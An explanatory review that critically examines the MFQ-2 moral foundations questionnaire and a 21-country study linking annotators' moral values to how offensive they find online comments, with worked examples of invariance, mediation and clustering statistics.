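The statement about foul language is a problem for research on offensive comments because it makes the purity score partly a measure of how much someone dislikes swearing. If swearing didn't bother Maya at all, her answer would be 1 instead of 5 and her purity score would drop to 11/6 ≈ 1.8. When a study finds that people with high purity scores are more offended by comments full of swear words, this overlap explains part of the result. Researchers can check how large that part is by recalculating purity from the other five statements.

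### Building and testing the MFQ-2

Atari and colleagues started with 116 statements and reduced them to 36 in four rounds. They tested the early versions in the United States, India, Iran, Ecuador and China so that the choice of statements would not depend on Americans alone. In the last round, 3,902 people in 19 other countries, about 200 in each, answered in one of six languages.

The researchers chose the statements mainly by factor analysis, which looks for groups of statements whose answers rise and fall together. Each group is a factor, and a statement's loading shows how closely its answers follow that factor. The statement on chastity had a loading of 0.84 on purity, but the one on foul language had only 0.29 on purity and almost as much (0.28) on loyalty. The body-as-temple statement followed authority (0.37) more closely than purity (0.21).

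The loadings for loyalty were also uneven. The three highest, from 0.70 to 0.83, were all for statements about loyalty to one's country, while a statement about the members of a sports team had a loading of only 0.10. A high loyalty score may therefore reflect patriotism more than loyalty to friends or teammates.

Researchers often judge the six-factor model as a whole by its comparative fit index (CFI), which measures how much better the model reproduces the relationships between answers than a model that assumes the answers are unrelated. The maximum is 1, and the usual standard is at least 0.95. The final questionnaire reached 0.979 when Atari and colleagues pooled all 19 countries, but they had just used the same data to discard the 14 worst statements, which would improve the fit. A stricter model that treated the countries as separate groups reached only 0.896, which is below the usual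 standard, although they describe it as a good fit.

The scores were mostly reliable, meaning the six answers behind each score were consistent with one another. On a scale from 0 to 1, average reliability ranged from 0.82 for purity to 0.90 for care. The lowest value in any country was 0.73, for purity in Japan.

A further study of 1,410 people, mostly Americans, tested 18 predictions about how the scores would relate to other measures, and 17 held. For example, care correlated with empathic concern at 0.63, and purity correlated with religiosity at 0.72. Across 30 outcomes, the MFQ-2 explained an average of 37% of the variation, compared with 30% for the MFQ-30. Most of these outcomes were other questionnaires that the same people filled in, so the study doesn't show that the MFQ-2 predicts what people do.

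The study also shows how comparable results from the two versions are. The old and new purity scores correlated at 0.76, but the old fairness score correlated at only 0.33 with equality and 0.20 with proportionality. It was more closely related to the new care score (0.45). Older findings about fairness are therefore not equivalent to findings about equality.

### Whether equal scores mean equal concern

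Comparing scores between groups requires measurement invariance, the condition that a questionnaire measures the same thing on the same scale in each group. A simple model of an answer shows what can go wrong:

average answer = intercept + loading × level of the foundation

The level is how much people really care about the foundation, which researchers can't observe directly. The intercept is the part of the answer that doesn't depend on this level. Researchers usually test three conditions, each stricter than the one before:

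- **Configural invariance:** the same statements belong together in every group. If the body-as-temple statement belongs with purity in one country but with health in another, the purity scores are not measuring the same thing.
- **Metric invariance:** the loadings are also equal, so a given increase in purity raises the answers by the same amount everywhere. Researchers can then compare relationships between groups, such as how strongly purity predicts offence.
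- **Scalar invariance:** the intercepts are equal as well, so people with the same level of purity give the same answers on average, wherever they live. Only then can researchers safely compare average scores.

Suppose people in two regions, North and South, care equally about purity. The average level of concern is 2.0 in both, and every loading is 0.8. All six intercepts are 1.0 in the North, but three of them are 1.9 in the South, perhaps because schools there teach children to praise chastity and call the body a temple, so that adults endorse these phrases regardless of how much they care about purity.

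- North, all six statements: 1.0 + 0.8 × 2.0 = 2.6
- South, three statements: 1.0 + 0.8 × 2.0 = 2.6
- South, the other three: 1.9 + 0.8 × 2.0 = 3.5
- Average purity score in the North: 2.6
- Average purity score in the South: (3 × 2.6 + 3 × 3.5) / 6 = 3.05

The South appears to care more about purity by 0.45 points, although there is no actual difference. Atari and colleagues found a gap of about the same size between Colombia (2.98) and Chile (2.54).

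For each foundation, Atari and colleagues compared 114 intercepts, one for each of six statements in 19 countries. Their method allows up to 25% of the intercepts to deviate. Five foundations passed, though loyalty, at 24.6%, would have failed with one more deviating intercept. Purity failed at 39.5%. Atari and colleagues attribute this mostly to Argentina and Chile, but those two countries account for only 10 of about 45 deviating intercepts. Without the two countries, the share would still be about 34%.

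This weakens one of the paper's main findings about culture. Purity was the foundation most strongly associated with a country's cultural distance from the United States, but its national averages are also the hardest to compare.

Experts disagree about which level of measurement invariance is needed. Wild, Fobi and Möhring (2025), in *Inspecting the factors of individualizing and binding moral value orientation*, report that some consider scalar invariance essential for comparing averages, while others think configural or metric invariance is enough for many psychological questions. The level needed depends largely on the research question. Researchers need to compare national averages to argue that Egyptians take more offence than the Irish because they care more about purity, but not to study whether Egyptians with high purity scores take more offence than other Egyptians.

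### Problems with the older questionnaire

The MFQ-30 has a weaker record outside the West. Iurino and Saucier tested a 20-question short form in 27 countries. The Dutch validation study *Moral Foundations Questionnaire and Moral Foundations Sacredness Scale* reports that the five-factor model produced mathematically impossible estimates in most of those countries because the factors overlapped too much. The data didn't support five separate foundations, so there was little basis for comparing averages. The short form is a harder test than the full questionnaire because it has only four questions per foundation. But when Atari, Graham and Dehghani compared Iran and the United States, the full version also failed at all three levels of invariance.

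Doğruyol, Alper and Yilmaz also used the short form in *The five-factor model of the moral foundations theory is stable* (2019), but reached a more favourable conclusion, finding support for five factors across 30 societies. Atari and colleagues object that the study divided the world into just two groups, Western and non-Western, which can hide differences between countries. Even in this study, the loadings differed between the two groups, so it does not support comparing average scores.

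The MFQ also has problems in Western samples. *Remapping the foundations of morality* (Zakharin and Bates, 2021) tested the existing models of the questionnaire and confirmed that they fit poorly. It developed a better model of the same questions, but most studies still add up the answers in the traditional way.

In 2016, Don Davis, Kenneth Rice and colleagues objected that Black Americans are on average both more religious and more liberal than white Americans, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that the binding foundations are linked to conservatism. Nearly nine in ten participants in the study behind the questionnaire were white. As PsyPost reported, Davis and colleagues surveyed 1,183 Black and white undergraduates and found that conservatism was less closely related to authority and purity among the Black students.

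The questionnaire reached metric but not scalar invariance between Black and white students, so researchers can compare how scores relate to other variables in each group, but not the groups' average scores. The finding about conservatism can stand because it compares relationships. It is evidence more against a general claim about liberals and conservatives than against the questionnaire. The data would not support a claim that Black students care more or less about purity than white students, because that would require comparing averages.

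### Later tests of the MFQ-2

Atari and colleagues chose the statements to suit their own data, so tests by other researchers matter a lot. According to Wild and colleagues, a Turkish study and a 2023 study by Zakharin and Bates in the United States and Britain both supported the six factors. However, Zakharin and Bates found that loyalty to one's group and loyalty to one's nation were separate, which fits the uneven loadings of the loyalty statements.

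Wild and colleagues analysed the answers of 1,049 student teachers at a university in Ghana. The six-factor model had a CFI of 0.980, well above the usual standard, but a model with only one general moral factor also passed, with 0.956. The one-factor model passed two of the three other measures of fit and narrowly missed the third. Six factors fit these data better than one, but the usual standards do little to distinguish the two models.

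Reliability was also lower than in the original study, at 0.58 for purity, 0.66 for proportionality and 0.67 for equality, all below the usual minimum of 0.70. Wild and colleagues also tried to combine the six foundations into two broad groups, individualizing and binding. The estimated correlation between the groups was 0.97, so they were almost indistinguishable in this sample.

Purity had a correlation of only 0.19 with religiosity in Ghana, compared with 0.72 in the mostly American sample. The purity statements may mean something different to Ghanaian students. But the students also rated their religiosity at 8.1 out of 10 on average, on a single question, and when nearly everyone is religious, there is little variation for purity to predict. The low reliability of the purity score would weaken the correlation further.

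Men and women in Ghana did meet all three conditions of invariance, and a stricter fourth one, so their averages are comparable. Musa, Müller and Hopp (2026) plan a test in Germany and registered their methods in *Validation of the moral foundations questionnaire-2 (MFQ-2) in Germany* before collecting answers from about 1,200 people.

### Habits of answering

Some people agree with most statements regardless of their content, a habit psychologists call acquiescence. Questionnaires often guard against it with reversed statements. Someone who agrees both that chastity is important and that it is unimportant shows this habit. Neither version of the MFQ has reversed statements, so a person who agrees with everything gets a high score on every foundation. Acquiescence also makes answers more consistent, so it can raise reliability without making the scores more accurate.

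Acquiescence might explain some of the validation study's results. People who scored high on equality were more likely to favour distributing rewards by merit, with a correlation of 0.42. The correlation for proportionality was only slightly higher (0.50), although equality and proportionality were themselves unrelated. More strangely, purity correlated at 0.43 with a psychopathy scale that includes statements about enjoying manipulating others. Acquiescence can't be the whole explanation, because care correlated negatively with the same scale.

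Differences between national averages may also reflect how people use the rating scale. Egypt had the highest average on five of the six foundations, while Japan had the lowest on five. Egypt's purity score was 4.19 and Japan's was 2.63, a difference of 1.56 points. But the average of all six scores was 4.18 in Egypt and 2.73 in Japan. Relative to these averages, the two countries' purity scores differed by only about 0.1. Egyptians may care more about all six foundations, or they may just choose higher numbers. It is hard to tell which with an invariance test, because a habit that raises all the answers by a similar amount has the same effect on the scores as greater concern.

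These habits matter more when the same people also rate how offensive comments are. Suppose Leo has exactly the same views as Maya but tends to choose the next number up. Both give the statement about foul language a 5, the top of the scale, but his other five purity answers are each one point higher than hers. His purity score is therefore 20/6 ≈ 3.3 instead of 2.5, and he gives a rude comment a 4 where she gives it a 3. A researcher with many such pairs would find that people with higher purity scores rate comments as more offensive, even though their morals didn't cause the pattern. Leo's habit is a preference for high numbers rather than acquiescence, since rating a comment's offensiveness doesn't involve agreeing with a statement, but the two habits have the same effect on MFQ-2 scores.

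Other people prefer the ends of the scale or avoid them. Wild and colleagues point out that such habits differ systematically between cultures. Here are two invented readers with the same opinions:

| | Care | Purity | Rating of a vicious comment | Rating of a mild comment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Avoids the ends | 4 | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| Prefers the ends | 5 | 1 | 5 | 1 |

Care seems to increase offence at the vicious comment and reduce it at the mild one, while purity seems to do the opposite. All four patterns come from how these readers use the scale.

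One remedy is to subtract each person's average over all 36 answers from their six scores, which corrects for a general tendency to choose high numbers. However, the adjusted scores always add up to zero, so a person who truly cares more than others about all six foundations no longer stands out. The adjustment also doesn't correct for a tendency to choose the ends of the scale.

Researchers can also compare how the same person rates different comments. If Leo gives high numbers to everything, he will give them to an insult about someone's driving as well as to the remark about the holy book. If people with high purity scores rate the remark as much worse than the insult, and other readers see little difference between the two, a preference for high numbers would not explain the pattern.

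## How moral concerns relate to offence in 21 countries

Davani and colleagues had the same people in 21 countries rate online comments and fill in the MFQ-2, so each person's ratings can be compared with their moral concerns. In Study 1 they tested whether people in different parts of the world find the same comments equally offensive, and in Study 2 whether moral concerns help explain the differences. They conclude in the abstract that moral values play "a far more important role" than geography and culture. People within a country do differ much more than countries do, but the moral scores seem to account for only a small part of those individual differences.

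### Who rated what

The 4,309 participants came from eight regions of similar size:

| Region | Countries and number of participants |
|---|---|
| Arab Culture | Egypt 225, United Arab Emirates 234, Qatar 57 |
| Indian Cultural Sphere | India 444, Singapore 110 |
| Latin America | Brazil 237, Mexico 163, Argentina 149 |
| North America | Canada 378, United States 173 |
| Oceania | New Zealand 333, Australia 184 |
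| Sinosphere | Vietnam 221, China 176, Japan 100, South Korea 43 |
| Sub-Saharan Africa | Nigeria 366, Ghana 164 |
| Western Europe | United Kingdom 305, Netherlands 138, Germany 109 |

Eastern Europe is missing because Russia's war in Ukraine halted data collection there. The researchers set limits on gender and age to make the regions comparable, but didn't always meet them. For example, at least 15% of each region's participants were supposed to be 50 or older, but in Sub-Saharan Africa only about 10% were. Participants had to report a high level of English because the study was in English.

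The 4,554 comments came from Jigsaw's toxicity datasets and were far from a random sample. Half were likely to divide people, because Jigsaw's own annotators had given them average toxicity scores near the middle of the scale. Another 40% mentioned a group defined by gender, sexual orientation or religion. The last 10% contained moral language, according to a classifier trained on the Moral Foundations Twitter Corpus. People would probably agree more about the comments they see on an ordinary day.

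Each participant rated 35 real comments and five harmless checks, such as "Ditto to everything said here." The researchers removed anyone who found a check offensive, finished unusually fast or slowly, or gave similar answers to everything. After these removals, each real comment had about 33 ratings, with at least three from every region.

Participants were told that offensiveness may depend on context, which they didn't have, and were asked for their best judgement. Half of them also saw "extremely offensive" defined as profanity or rude language meant to insult a person or group. Participants completed the MFQ-2 after the ratings.

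Ratings in the published *D3code* dataset (Davani, Díaz and colleagues, 2024) run from 0 (not offensive at all) to 4 (extremely offensive), with a separate code for comments that a participant did not understand. An average of 1 is therefore near the bottom of the scale.

### Regional averages

Participants from Arab Culture gave the highest ratings, averaging 1.19, followed by Latin America at 1.13. The Sinosphere and Oceania had the lowest averages, both 0.80. Of the 28 possible pairs of regions, 25 differed by more than chance would explain. The exceptions were Sub-Saharan Africa and the Indian Cultural Sphere; Western Europe and North America; and the Sinosphere and Oceania.

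The largest gap, 0.39 points, is modest. It is roughly equivalent to the average participant from Arab Culture rating 14 of the 35 comments one step higher than the average participant from Oceania and giving the other 21 the same rating. Individual ratings vary much more, with standard deviations between 1.19 and 1.48 in these four regions.

Davani and colleagues checked whether the make-up of the samples could explain the differences between regions. They used F values, which compare the variation between groups with the variation within them and would be around 1 if the regions didn't differ. The F value was 31.48 without adjustment, 28.95 after adjustment for age, 32.24 for gender, 32.42 for self-reported social and economic status, and 31.16 for the way the researchers had selected the comments. None of these factors explains much of the difference between regions. But the researchers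 adjusted for only one factor at a time and didn't include politics, religion or education.

Giving participants a definition did little to reduce disagreement between regions. The F value for region was 15.22 among participants who had read the definition and 18.95 among those who relied on their own sense of the word. The regions may have agreed slightly more when everyone had the same definition, but the paper reports no test of whether the difference is statistically significant. The small effect is unsurprising, because people who share a definition still have to decide what counts as "strongly impolite".

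### The Chinese sample

Grouping countries by region also hides large differences between them. Egypt, Brazil, India and Argentina each averaged above 1.2, while China averaged below 0.6. The gap between China and any of those four is therefore larger than the gap between the highest and lowest regions.

China also lowers the Sinosphere's average. If Chinese participants averaged at most 0.6, those from the rest of the Sinosphere must have averaged about 0.9 or more for the region to average 0.80. Without China, the region would no longer tie with Oceania for the lowest average.

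Davani and colleagues suggest that China may have different norms of language use, or that this group of participants was unusual. About two thirds of them were between 30 and 50 years old, a larger share than in any other country. The researchers repeated the regional analysis without China and report that the results held.

Excluding China did change some other results. The researchers compared each country's ratings with an index of its cultural similarity to the United States. With China included, ratings were 0.96 points lower for each additional point on the index, but the p-value was 0.18. A p-value is the probability of a result at least this far from zero if there were no relationship, and researchers usually want it to be below 0.05. Without China, the estimated drop grew to 1.54 points and the p-value fell to 0.005. Because this result depends on whether one country is included,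 it is safer to treat the relationship as a lead for further research.

The same goes for the comparison with Geert Hofstede's six dimensions of national culture. Ratings were higher in countries that score high on uncertainty avoidance and individualism, among other dimensions. The result for individualism is hard to reconcile with the lower ratings in countries similar to the United States, because Hofstede considered the United States highly individualistic.

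### How mediation works

Study 2 used mediation analysis, which tests whether a third variable statistically accounts for part of the relationship between one variable and an outcome. For example, people in some regions may care more about protecting others from harm, and people who care more about this may find comments more offensive. Care would then account for part of the difference between regions in how offensive people find comments.

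Hayes and Preacher (2014), in *Statistical mediation analysis with a multicategorical independent variable*, explain how to calculate this with two equations. For two regions, coded 0 and 1, they would be:

care = i₁ + a × region + error

rating = i₂ + c′ × region + b × care + error

The i terms are intercepts. The coefficient *a* is the difference in average care between the two regions. The coefficient *b* is the difference in ratings between people from the same region whose care scores are one point apart. The *indirect effect*, a × b, is the part of the regional difference in ratings that care accounts for. The *direct effect*, c′, is the difference in ratings between people from the two regions who have the same care score. The two effects add up to the total difference in ratings between the regions.

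Suppose two invented regions have average care scores of 3.9 and 4.3 and average ratings of 0.90 and 1.10, and that each extra point of care goes with a rating 0.14 higher:

- a = 4.3 − 3.9 = 0.4
- b = 0.14
- indirect effect = 0.4 × 0.14 = 0.056
- total difference = 1.10 − 0.90 = 0.20
- direct effect = 0.20 − 0.056 = 0.144

Care accounts for 28% of the difference in ratings between these regions. This indirect effect would be zero if the regions had the same average care score or if care were unrelated to the ratings.

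### Results for the six foundations

Davani and colleagues averaged each participant's ratings and then tested each of the six foundations separately as a mediator. Only care and purity were significant, with average causal mediation effects (indirect effects) of −0.034 (p < 0.001) and −0.007 (p = 0.004), respectively. The paper gives no estimates for equality, proportionality, loyalty or authority, so readers can't tell whether their effects were close to zero or too uncertain to distinguish from it.

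The paper does show how strongly each foundation varies between regions. The middle column below is calculated from the published F values.

| Foundation | Share of the variation in scores that lies between regions | Reported mediation effect |
|---|---|---|
| Care | 5% | −0.034 |
| Equality | 2% | Not significant |
| Proportionality | 8% | Not significant |
| Loyalty | 21% | Not significant |
| Authority | 14% | Not significant |
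| Purity | 25% | −0.007 |

Loyalty and authority scores differ a lot between regions, so they meet the first condition for mediating regional differences in offence. If they don't mediate them, the most likely reason is that people who score higher on loyalty and authority are not much more offended than others from the same region. The result for equality is less informative, because the regions have such similar scores that equality could hardly explain differences in offence between them, even if it strongly affected how offended individuals were.

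Both reported effects are small. The indirect effect for care, 0.034, is equivalent to each participant rating about one of the 35 comments one step differently. The effect for purity is equivalent to about one in four participants doing so. The effects are about 9% (care) and 2% (purity) of the largest gap between regions, which is 0.39 points. The low p-values mean that the effects are unlikely to be zero, which is easier to establish with thousands of participants.

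The purity result also depends heavily on the Chinese participants. Without these 176 people, about 4% of the sample, the effect of purity doubled to −0.015 and the effect of care grew to −0.043. In most regions, people with higher care and purity scores gave higher ratings, most clearly in Arab Culture. The relationship was reversed in the Sinosphere, which Davani and colleagues attribute to the Chinese data.

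### One figure for eight regions

A single mediation effect is easy to interpret with two groups but harder with eight regions, because the differences in both perceived offensiveness and care vary from pair to pair. For example, Egypt and its neighbours differ from Oceania by one amount and from Latin America by another.

Hayes and Preacher show what to do instead, using an experiment in which 60 people browsed the web through a portal. The portal was not customized to their interests at all, moderately customized or highly customized. The question was whether customization made people like the portal more because it felt more interactive. One additional point of perceived interactivity went with an attitude 0.359 points more favourable. With three groups, there are two indirect effects, each relative to a reference group:

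| Reference group | Indirect effects of the other two groups |
|---|---|
| No customization | Moderate: 0.57; high: 0.81 |
| Moderate customization | None: −0.57; high: 0.24 |

The second row is calculated from the same published data, but the figures and even their signs depend on the reference group. Eight regions give seven such effects for any reference group, and 28 pairs to compare.

Davani and colleagues give one figure per foundation and don't explain which regions it compares. Each figure could be the indirect effect for just two of the eight regions. According to R Documentation's *Causal Mediation Analysis*, a common function in the statistics language R compares the values 0 and 1 unless the user specifies others. Davani and colleagues could also have numbered the regions from 1 to 8 and calculated the effect of moving up by one, but then the result would depend on an arbitrary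 order. They don't name their software, so both explanations are guesses.

This also explains why the effect of care can be negative even though people with higher care scores were found to be more offended. If the figure compares two regions, people in the second one have lower care scores on average and therefore give slightly lower ratings. The sign depends on which group is the reference, and reversing the comparison would make the effect +0.034.

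By a rough calculation, most of the 0.39 gap between Arab Culture and Oceania must have causes other than care and purity, unless these are much more strongly related to ratings between countries than within them. Elsewhere in the paper, among people from the same country, ratings are 0.14 higher for each additional point of care and 0.05 higher for each point of purity. For care to account for the whole gap, the regions' averages would have to differ by 0.39/0.14 ≈ 2.8 points, which is implausible on a scale from 1 to 5 because most people in all regions score high on care. For purity, the difference would have to be 7.8 points, and the scale covers only four.

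*Cross-cultural differences in evaluating offensive language and the role of moral foundations*, a 2023 workshop abstract, described care and purity as the mediating factor "driving these differences". The later paper states more cautiously that they significantly mediate the differences, which is closer to the evidence if readers don't take "significantly" to mean "largely".

### A country's average and a person's deviation

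The relationship between care and offence could exist at two levels. Countries where people care more could be more easily offended, and within each country, people who care more than their compatriots could be too. Davani and colleagues separated the two by splitting each score:

care score = country's average + person's deviation from that average

Take two invented participants. Amina has a care score of 4.6 in a country with an average of 4.2, and Lars has a score of 4.2 in a country with an average of 3.8. Both deviate from their country's average by +0.4, although Amina's score is higher. The researchers then estimated separate coefficients for the average and the deviation, and did the same for purity:

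| | Country's average | Person's deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Care | 0.27 (p = 0.087) | 0.14 (p < 0.001) |
| Purity | 0.05 (p = 0.530) | 0.05 (p < 0.001) |

A person whose care score is one point above their country's average gives ratings 0.14 points higher, which over 35 comments is equivalent to rating five of them one step higher. For a purity score one point above average, the equivalent is about two comments. Amina and Lars have care scores only 0.4 points above their countries' averages, which would lead each of them to rate about two comments one step higher than a typical compatriot.

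The coefficients don't support the paper's conclusion that individual moral concerns have a "more sizeable impact" than country-level ones. For care, the country-level coefficient is almost twice as large as the individual one, and for purity the two are equal. The country-level estimates are less certain, however. The p-value for the country-level care coefficient implies a 95% interval of roughly −0.04 to 0.58, so the true figure could be zero, the same as the individual coefficient or four times as large. The interval for the country-level purity coefficient runs from about −0.11 to 0.21.

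The uncertainty comes from having only 21 country averages, even though thousands of people contribute to the individual coefficients. Davani and colleagues estimated South Korea's average from just 43 participants. Using simulations, Bryan and Jenkins found in *Multilevel modelling of country effects* (2016) that with many people but few countries, estimates of individual-level effects are reliable but estimates of country effects are likely to be unreliable. A non-significant result from 21 countries is therefore weak evidence that national moral norms don't matter.

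The meaning of the 0.27 is also somewhat uncertain. In one sentence, the paper lists the predictors as the country's average and the person's full score, rather than the average and the person's deviation from it. If the regression used the full score, 0.27 would be the amount by which the country-level coefficient exceeds the individual one, and the country-level coefficient would be 0.27 + 0.14 = 0.41. The surrounding text describes the deviation, so the table above follows the more natural reading.

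One argument for the paper's conclusion is that national averages probably lie much closer together than individual scores. Two people from the same country who are a full point apart on care would be expected to differ by 0.14 in their ratings, while two countries 0.3 points apart would be expected to differ by about 0.08 (0.27 × 0.3). Individual differences in care could therefore produce more of the overall disagreement despite the smaller coefficient. Establishing this would require knowing the spread at both levels and having a much more precise country-level estimate.

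### Moral values compared with region

The paper's broader claim that moral values matter far more than region is also based partly on a breakdown of the variation in ratings. Differences between individuals account for 39.5% of it, differences between countries for 2.9% and differences between regions for 0.7%. The remaining 57% or so comes from differences between comments and from variation the model doesn't explain.

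The 39.5% covers every lasting difference between participants from the same country. These differences may include years of experiencing online abuse, a job that involves reading comment sections, or a reluctance to use the top of a rating scale. They also include moral concerns, but the breakdown can't show how large a part those play, because it comes from the model in Study 1, which contains no moral scores.

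The published coefficients allow an estimate. The variance that a score contributes is its coefficient squared times the variance of the score. Suppose, generously, that care scores within a country have a standard deviation of a full point:

- variance due to care: 0.14² × 1² ≈ 0.02
- total variance of the ratings, with a standard deviation of about 1.3: 1.3² ≈ 1.7
- share due to care: 0.02 / 1.7 ≈ 1.2%

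The same calculation gives about 0.15% for purity. On these assumptions, personal differences in care explain around 3% of the variation between individuals and less of the overall variation than country and region together, which explain 3.6%. These results are far from showing that moral values matter much more than where people live.

The estimate could be too low. It leaves out the other four foundations, and error in the questionnaire makes relationships look weaker than they are. More importantly, the coefficients are averages over all kinds of comments. A reader who cares a lot about purity might be outraged by a comment that mocks a holy book but indifferent to an insult about someone's intelligence. If most of the comments are like the insult, the average effect of purity will be small even if its effect on some comments is large. Davani and colleagues chose comments from different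 categories partly so that researchers could study such patterns later, but they don't study them in this paper.

A more direct test would be to add all six scores to the model and see how far the 39.5% falls. Moral profiles would explain about a quarter of the differences between individuals if it fell to 30%, and almost none if it fell to 39%.

### Other explanations for the relationship

The small relationship between moral scores and ratings may not mean that moral concerns cause people to take offence. Hayes and Preacher stress that no statistical model can prove causality, and that omitting variables that affect both the mediator (here, moral concerns) and the outcome (the ratings) weakens the case for it. Researchers also cannot randomly assign people to a region or a level of care.

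How people use rating scales is one such variable. Someone like Leo, who tends to choose the next number up, would have higher moral scores and give higher ratings. The five harmless checks removed people who gave high numbers to everything, but Leo could still pass them. Better evidence against this explanation is that loyalty and authority did not mediate. A preference for high numbers would raise all six moral scores, so these two should have mediated as well.

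Most ratings in this study are low, so a tendency to choose the ends of the scale could hide the relationship between care and offence, or reverse it if the tendency were common enough in one country. This might partly explain the odd pattern in the Sinosphere, although the paper doesn't test that explanation.

The order of the questions could matter too. Everyone filled in the MFQ-2 after reading 40 comments, many of them about women, gay people or religious groups. Participants who had just rated a dozen comments as cruel might be more likely to say they care about suffering, in which case the ratings would influence the moral scores rather than the other way round. Giving half of the participants the questionnaire first would have helped check this.

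The effect for purity is only 0.05, and the questionnaire's statement about foul language could account for much of it. The first link in the mediation chain is also less certain for purity because it relies on comparing averages, which Atari and colleagues found hardest to do for this foundation. Davani and colleagues chose the MFQ-2 because its developers had validated it across many cultures, but the validation of the questionnaire as a whole doesn't solve the problem with purity.

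The researchers tested each foundation separately, reasoning that each is an independent score. The scores come from separate statements, but they can still be correlated. A person who cares about purity may also care about authority, be religious and dislike swearing. When purity is the only foundation in the model, its estimated effect includes the effects of whatever is correlated with it. The effects of care and purity also can't simply be added up, because they may partly be the same effect. A model with all six scores, plus religion and politics, would better estimate what each contributes. The researchers acknowledge that a different theory of morality, such as Morality as Cooperation, which has seven dimensions, could have produced different findings.

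The last major limitation is language. In countries such as Brazil, Egypt and Vietnam, people who are fluent in English are likely to be more educated than their compatriots and to have more contact with foreign media. An insult may also feel milder in a second language, or a reader may miss that it is a joke. Language can't fully explain the regional pattern, because Australians and New Zealanders, most of whom grew up with English, gave some of the lowest ratings. But differences in how well people understood the comments could still have affected the averages.

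Davani and colleagues reply that they wanted to imitate how companies collect labels for English texts, not to represent each region's population. These companies hire English speakers around the world and largely ignore cultural differences, so fluent English speakers are the right people to study for that purpose. Davani and colleagues also argue that their recruitment criteria reduce the risk of distortion from education, internet access and similar factors, and they recommend repeating the study in people's native languages. Their reply supports claims about annotators, but not claims about how easily Egyptians or Brazilians in general take offence.

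## Whether people with similar moral profiles judge alike

Moral scores are only weakly related to how offensive a person finds comments on average. But people with similar moral profiles might still object to the same comments, even if they are no more easily offended than others. Researchers test this by grouping annotators by moral profile and measuring how well the members of each group agree on each comment. In Davani and colleagues' 21-country study, the members of one moral group agreed notably well, but those of most groups agreed with one another no better than with outsiders. People from the same region usually agreed slightly better.

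### Sorting people by moral profile

Davani and colleagues grouped people using k-means clustering, which treats each person's six MFQ-2 scores as a point in six-dimensional space. The program starts with a few provisional profiles and assigns each person to the nearest one. It then replaces each profile with the average scores of the people assigned to it, and repeats both steps until the groups stop changing. The preprint calls this method k-means. The published paper calls it "K-nearest neighbors", which is a different technique, but its appendix describes k-means.

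Suppose Maya, with scores of 4.5 for care, 3.7 for equality, 3.2 for proportionality, 2.3 for loyalty, 2.5 for authority and 2.5 for purity, could join one of two invented groups. Group A has averages of 4.3, 3.6, 3.7, 3.2, 3.1 and 2.1, and Group B has averages of 4.7, 4.2, 4.4, 4.3, 4.4 and 4.3. The program adds up the squared differences:

- Group A: 0.2² + 0.1² + 0.5² + 0.9² + 0.6² + 0.4² = 1.63
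- Group B: 0.2² + 0.5² + 1.2² + 2.0² + 1.9² + 1.8² = 12.58

Maya joins Group A.

Adding more groups always improves the fit to the data, so Davani and colleagues chose six, the point after which another group improved it only slightly. The choice was partly a matter of judgement, and a different number would have produced different groups.

Davani and colleagues describe three of the six clusters, numbered 0 to 5. People in cluster 0 agreed most with all the moral statements and came mostly from the Indian Cultural Sphere, Sub-Saharan Africa and Arab Culture. People in cluster 3, the smallest, agreed least with most of the statements and came mostly from Western Europe, Oceania and the Sinosphere. Cluster 2 had low purity scores and moderate scores on the other foundations. Their preprint had described cluster 2 as low on all six foundations and listed it among both the high-scoring and the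 low-scoring clusters, so the published description is the one to use.

The method can group people by their answering habits as well as their morals. Leo, who shares Maya's views but tends to choose the next number up, could end up in a different cluster from hers. Clusters 0 and 3 differ mainly in how much people agreed with the statements overall, so they may partly separate people who tend to choose high numbers from people who don't.

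### The Group Association Index

To compare agreement inside a group with agreement across its border, Davani and colleagues used a measure from Prabhakaran, Homan and colleagues (2023), in *GRASP*. It builds on Krippendorff's alpha, which, like kappa, is 0 when agreement is no better than chance and 1 when it is perfect:

alpha = 1 − observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance

In-group reliability is the alpha for pairs of people within the group. Cross-group reliability is a similar figure for pairs with one person inside the group and one outside. The index is the ratio of the two:

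Group Association Index = in-group reliability / cross-group reliability

A value above 1 means members agree more with one another than with outsiders. Cluster 2 has an in-group reliability of 0.18 and a cross-group reliability of 0.12, so its index is 0.18/0.12 = 1.5. The published figure is 1.46 because the researchers calculated it from unrounded reliabilities.

An index of 1.46 sounds like a large difference, but both reliabilities are low. Prabhakaran and colleagues counted a rating of 3 or more out of 5 as "offensive" and anything lower as "not offensive". Suppose 30% of ratings are "offensive" in every group. Two random ratings would then differ with a probability of 2 × 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.42. For the 35 comments that each participant rated, this gives:

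- two people answering at random: 0.42 × 35 ≈ 14.7 disagreements
- a member of cluster 2 and an outsider: 0.42 × (1 − 0.12) × 35 ≈ 12.9
- two members of cluster 2: 0.42 × (1 − 0.18) × 35 ≈ 12.1

Even in the most united cluster, sharing a moral profile prevents less than one disagreement in 35 comments.

### Moral clusters compared with regions

The table gives the results for all 14 groups. To test each index, the researchers shuffled the annotators' group memberships many times and counted how often the shuffled groups produced a value as extreme. They then applied a stricter threshold for significance because, with so many tests, some will look significant by chance.

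| Group | In-group reliability | Cross-group reliability | Index | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sub-Saharan Africa | 0.14 | 0.10 | 1.36 | Yes |
| North America | 0.14 | 0.11 | 1.31 | Yes |
| Western Europe | 0.14 | 0.11 | 1.22 | Yes |
| Arab Culture | 0.13 | 0.11 | 1.17 | Only by the looser standard |
| Latin America | 0.13 | 0.11 | 1.15 | Only by the looser standard |
| Oceania | 0.12 | 0.10 | 1.15 | Only by the looser standard |
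| Indian Cultural Sphere | 0.10 | 0.10 | 1.04 | No |
| Sinosphere | 0.09 | 0.09 | 1.00 | No |
| Moral cluster 2 | 0.18 | 0.12 | 1.46 | Yes |
| Moral cluster 0 | 0.12 | 0.12 | 1.05 | No |
| Moral cluster 1 | 0.12 | 0.11 | 1.04 | No |
| Moral cluster 4 | 0.11 | 0.11 | 1.00 | No |
| Moral cluster 5 | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.97 | No |
| Moral cluster 3 | 0.07 | 0.10 | 0.75 | Yes, below 1 |

These results don't suggest that moral profile is generally a better way to group annotators than region. The highest index belongs to a moral cluster, but four of the other five clusters have indices close to 1. The average index is about 1.18 for regions and 1.05 for moral clusters. Davani and colleagues also write that the regions are generally more distinct in their perspectives.

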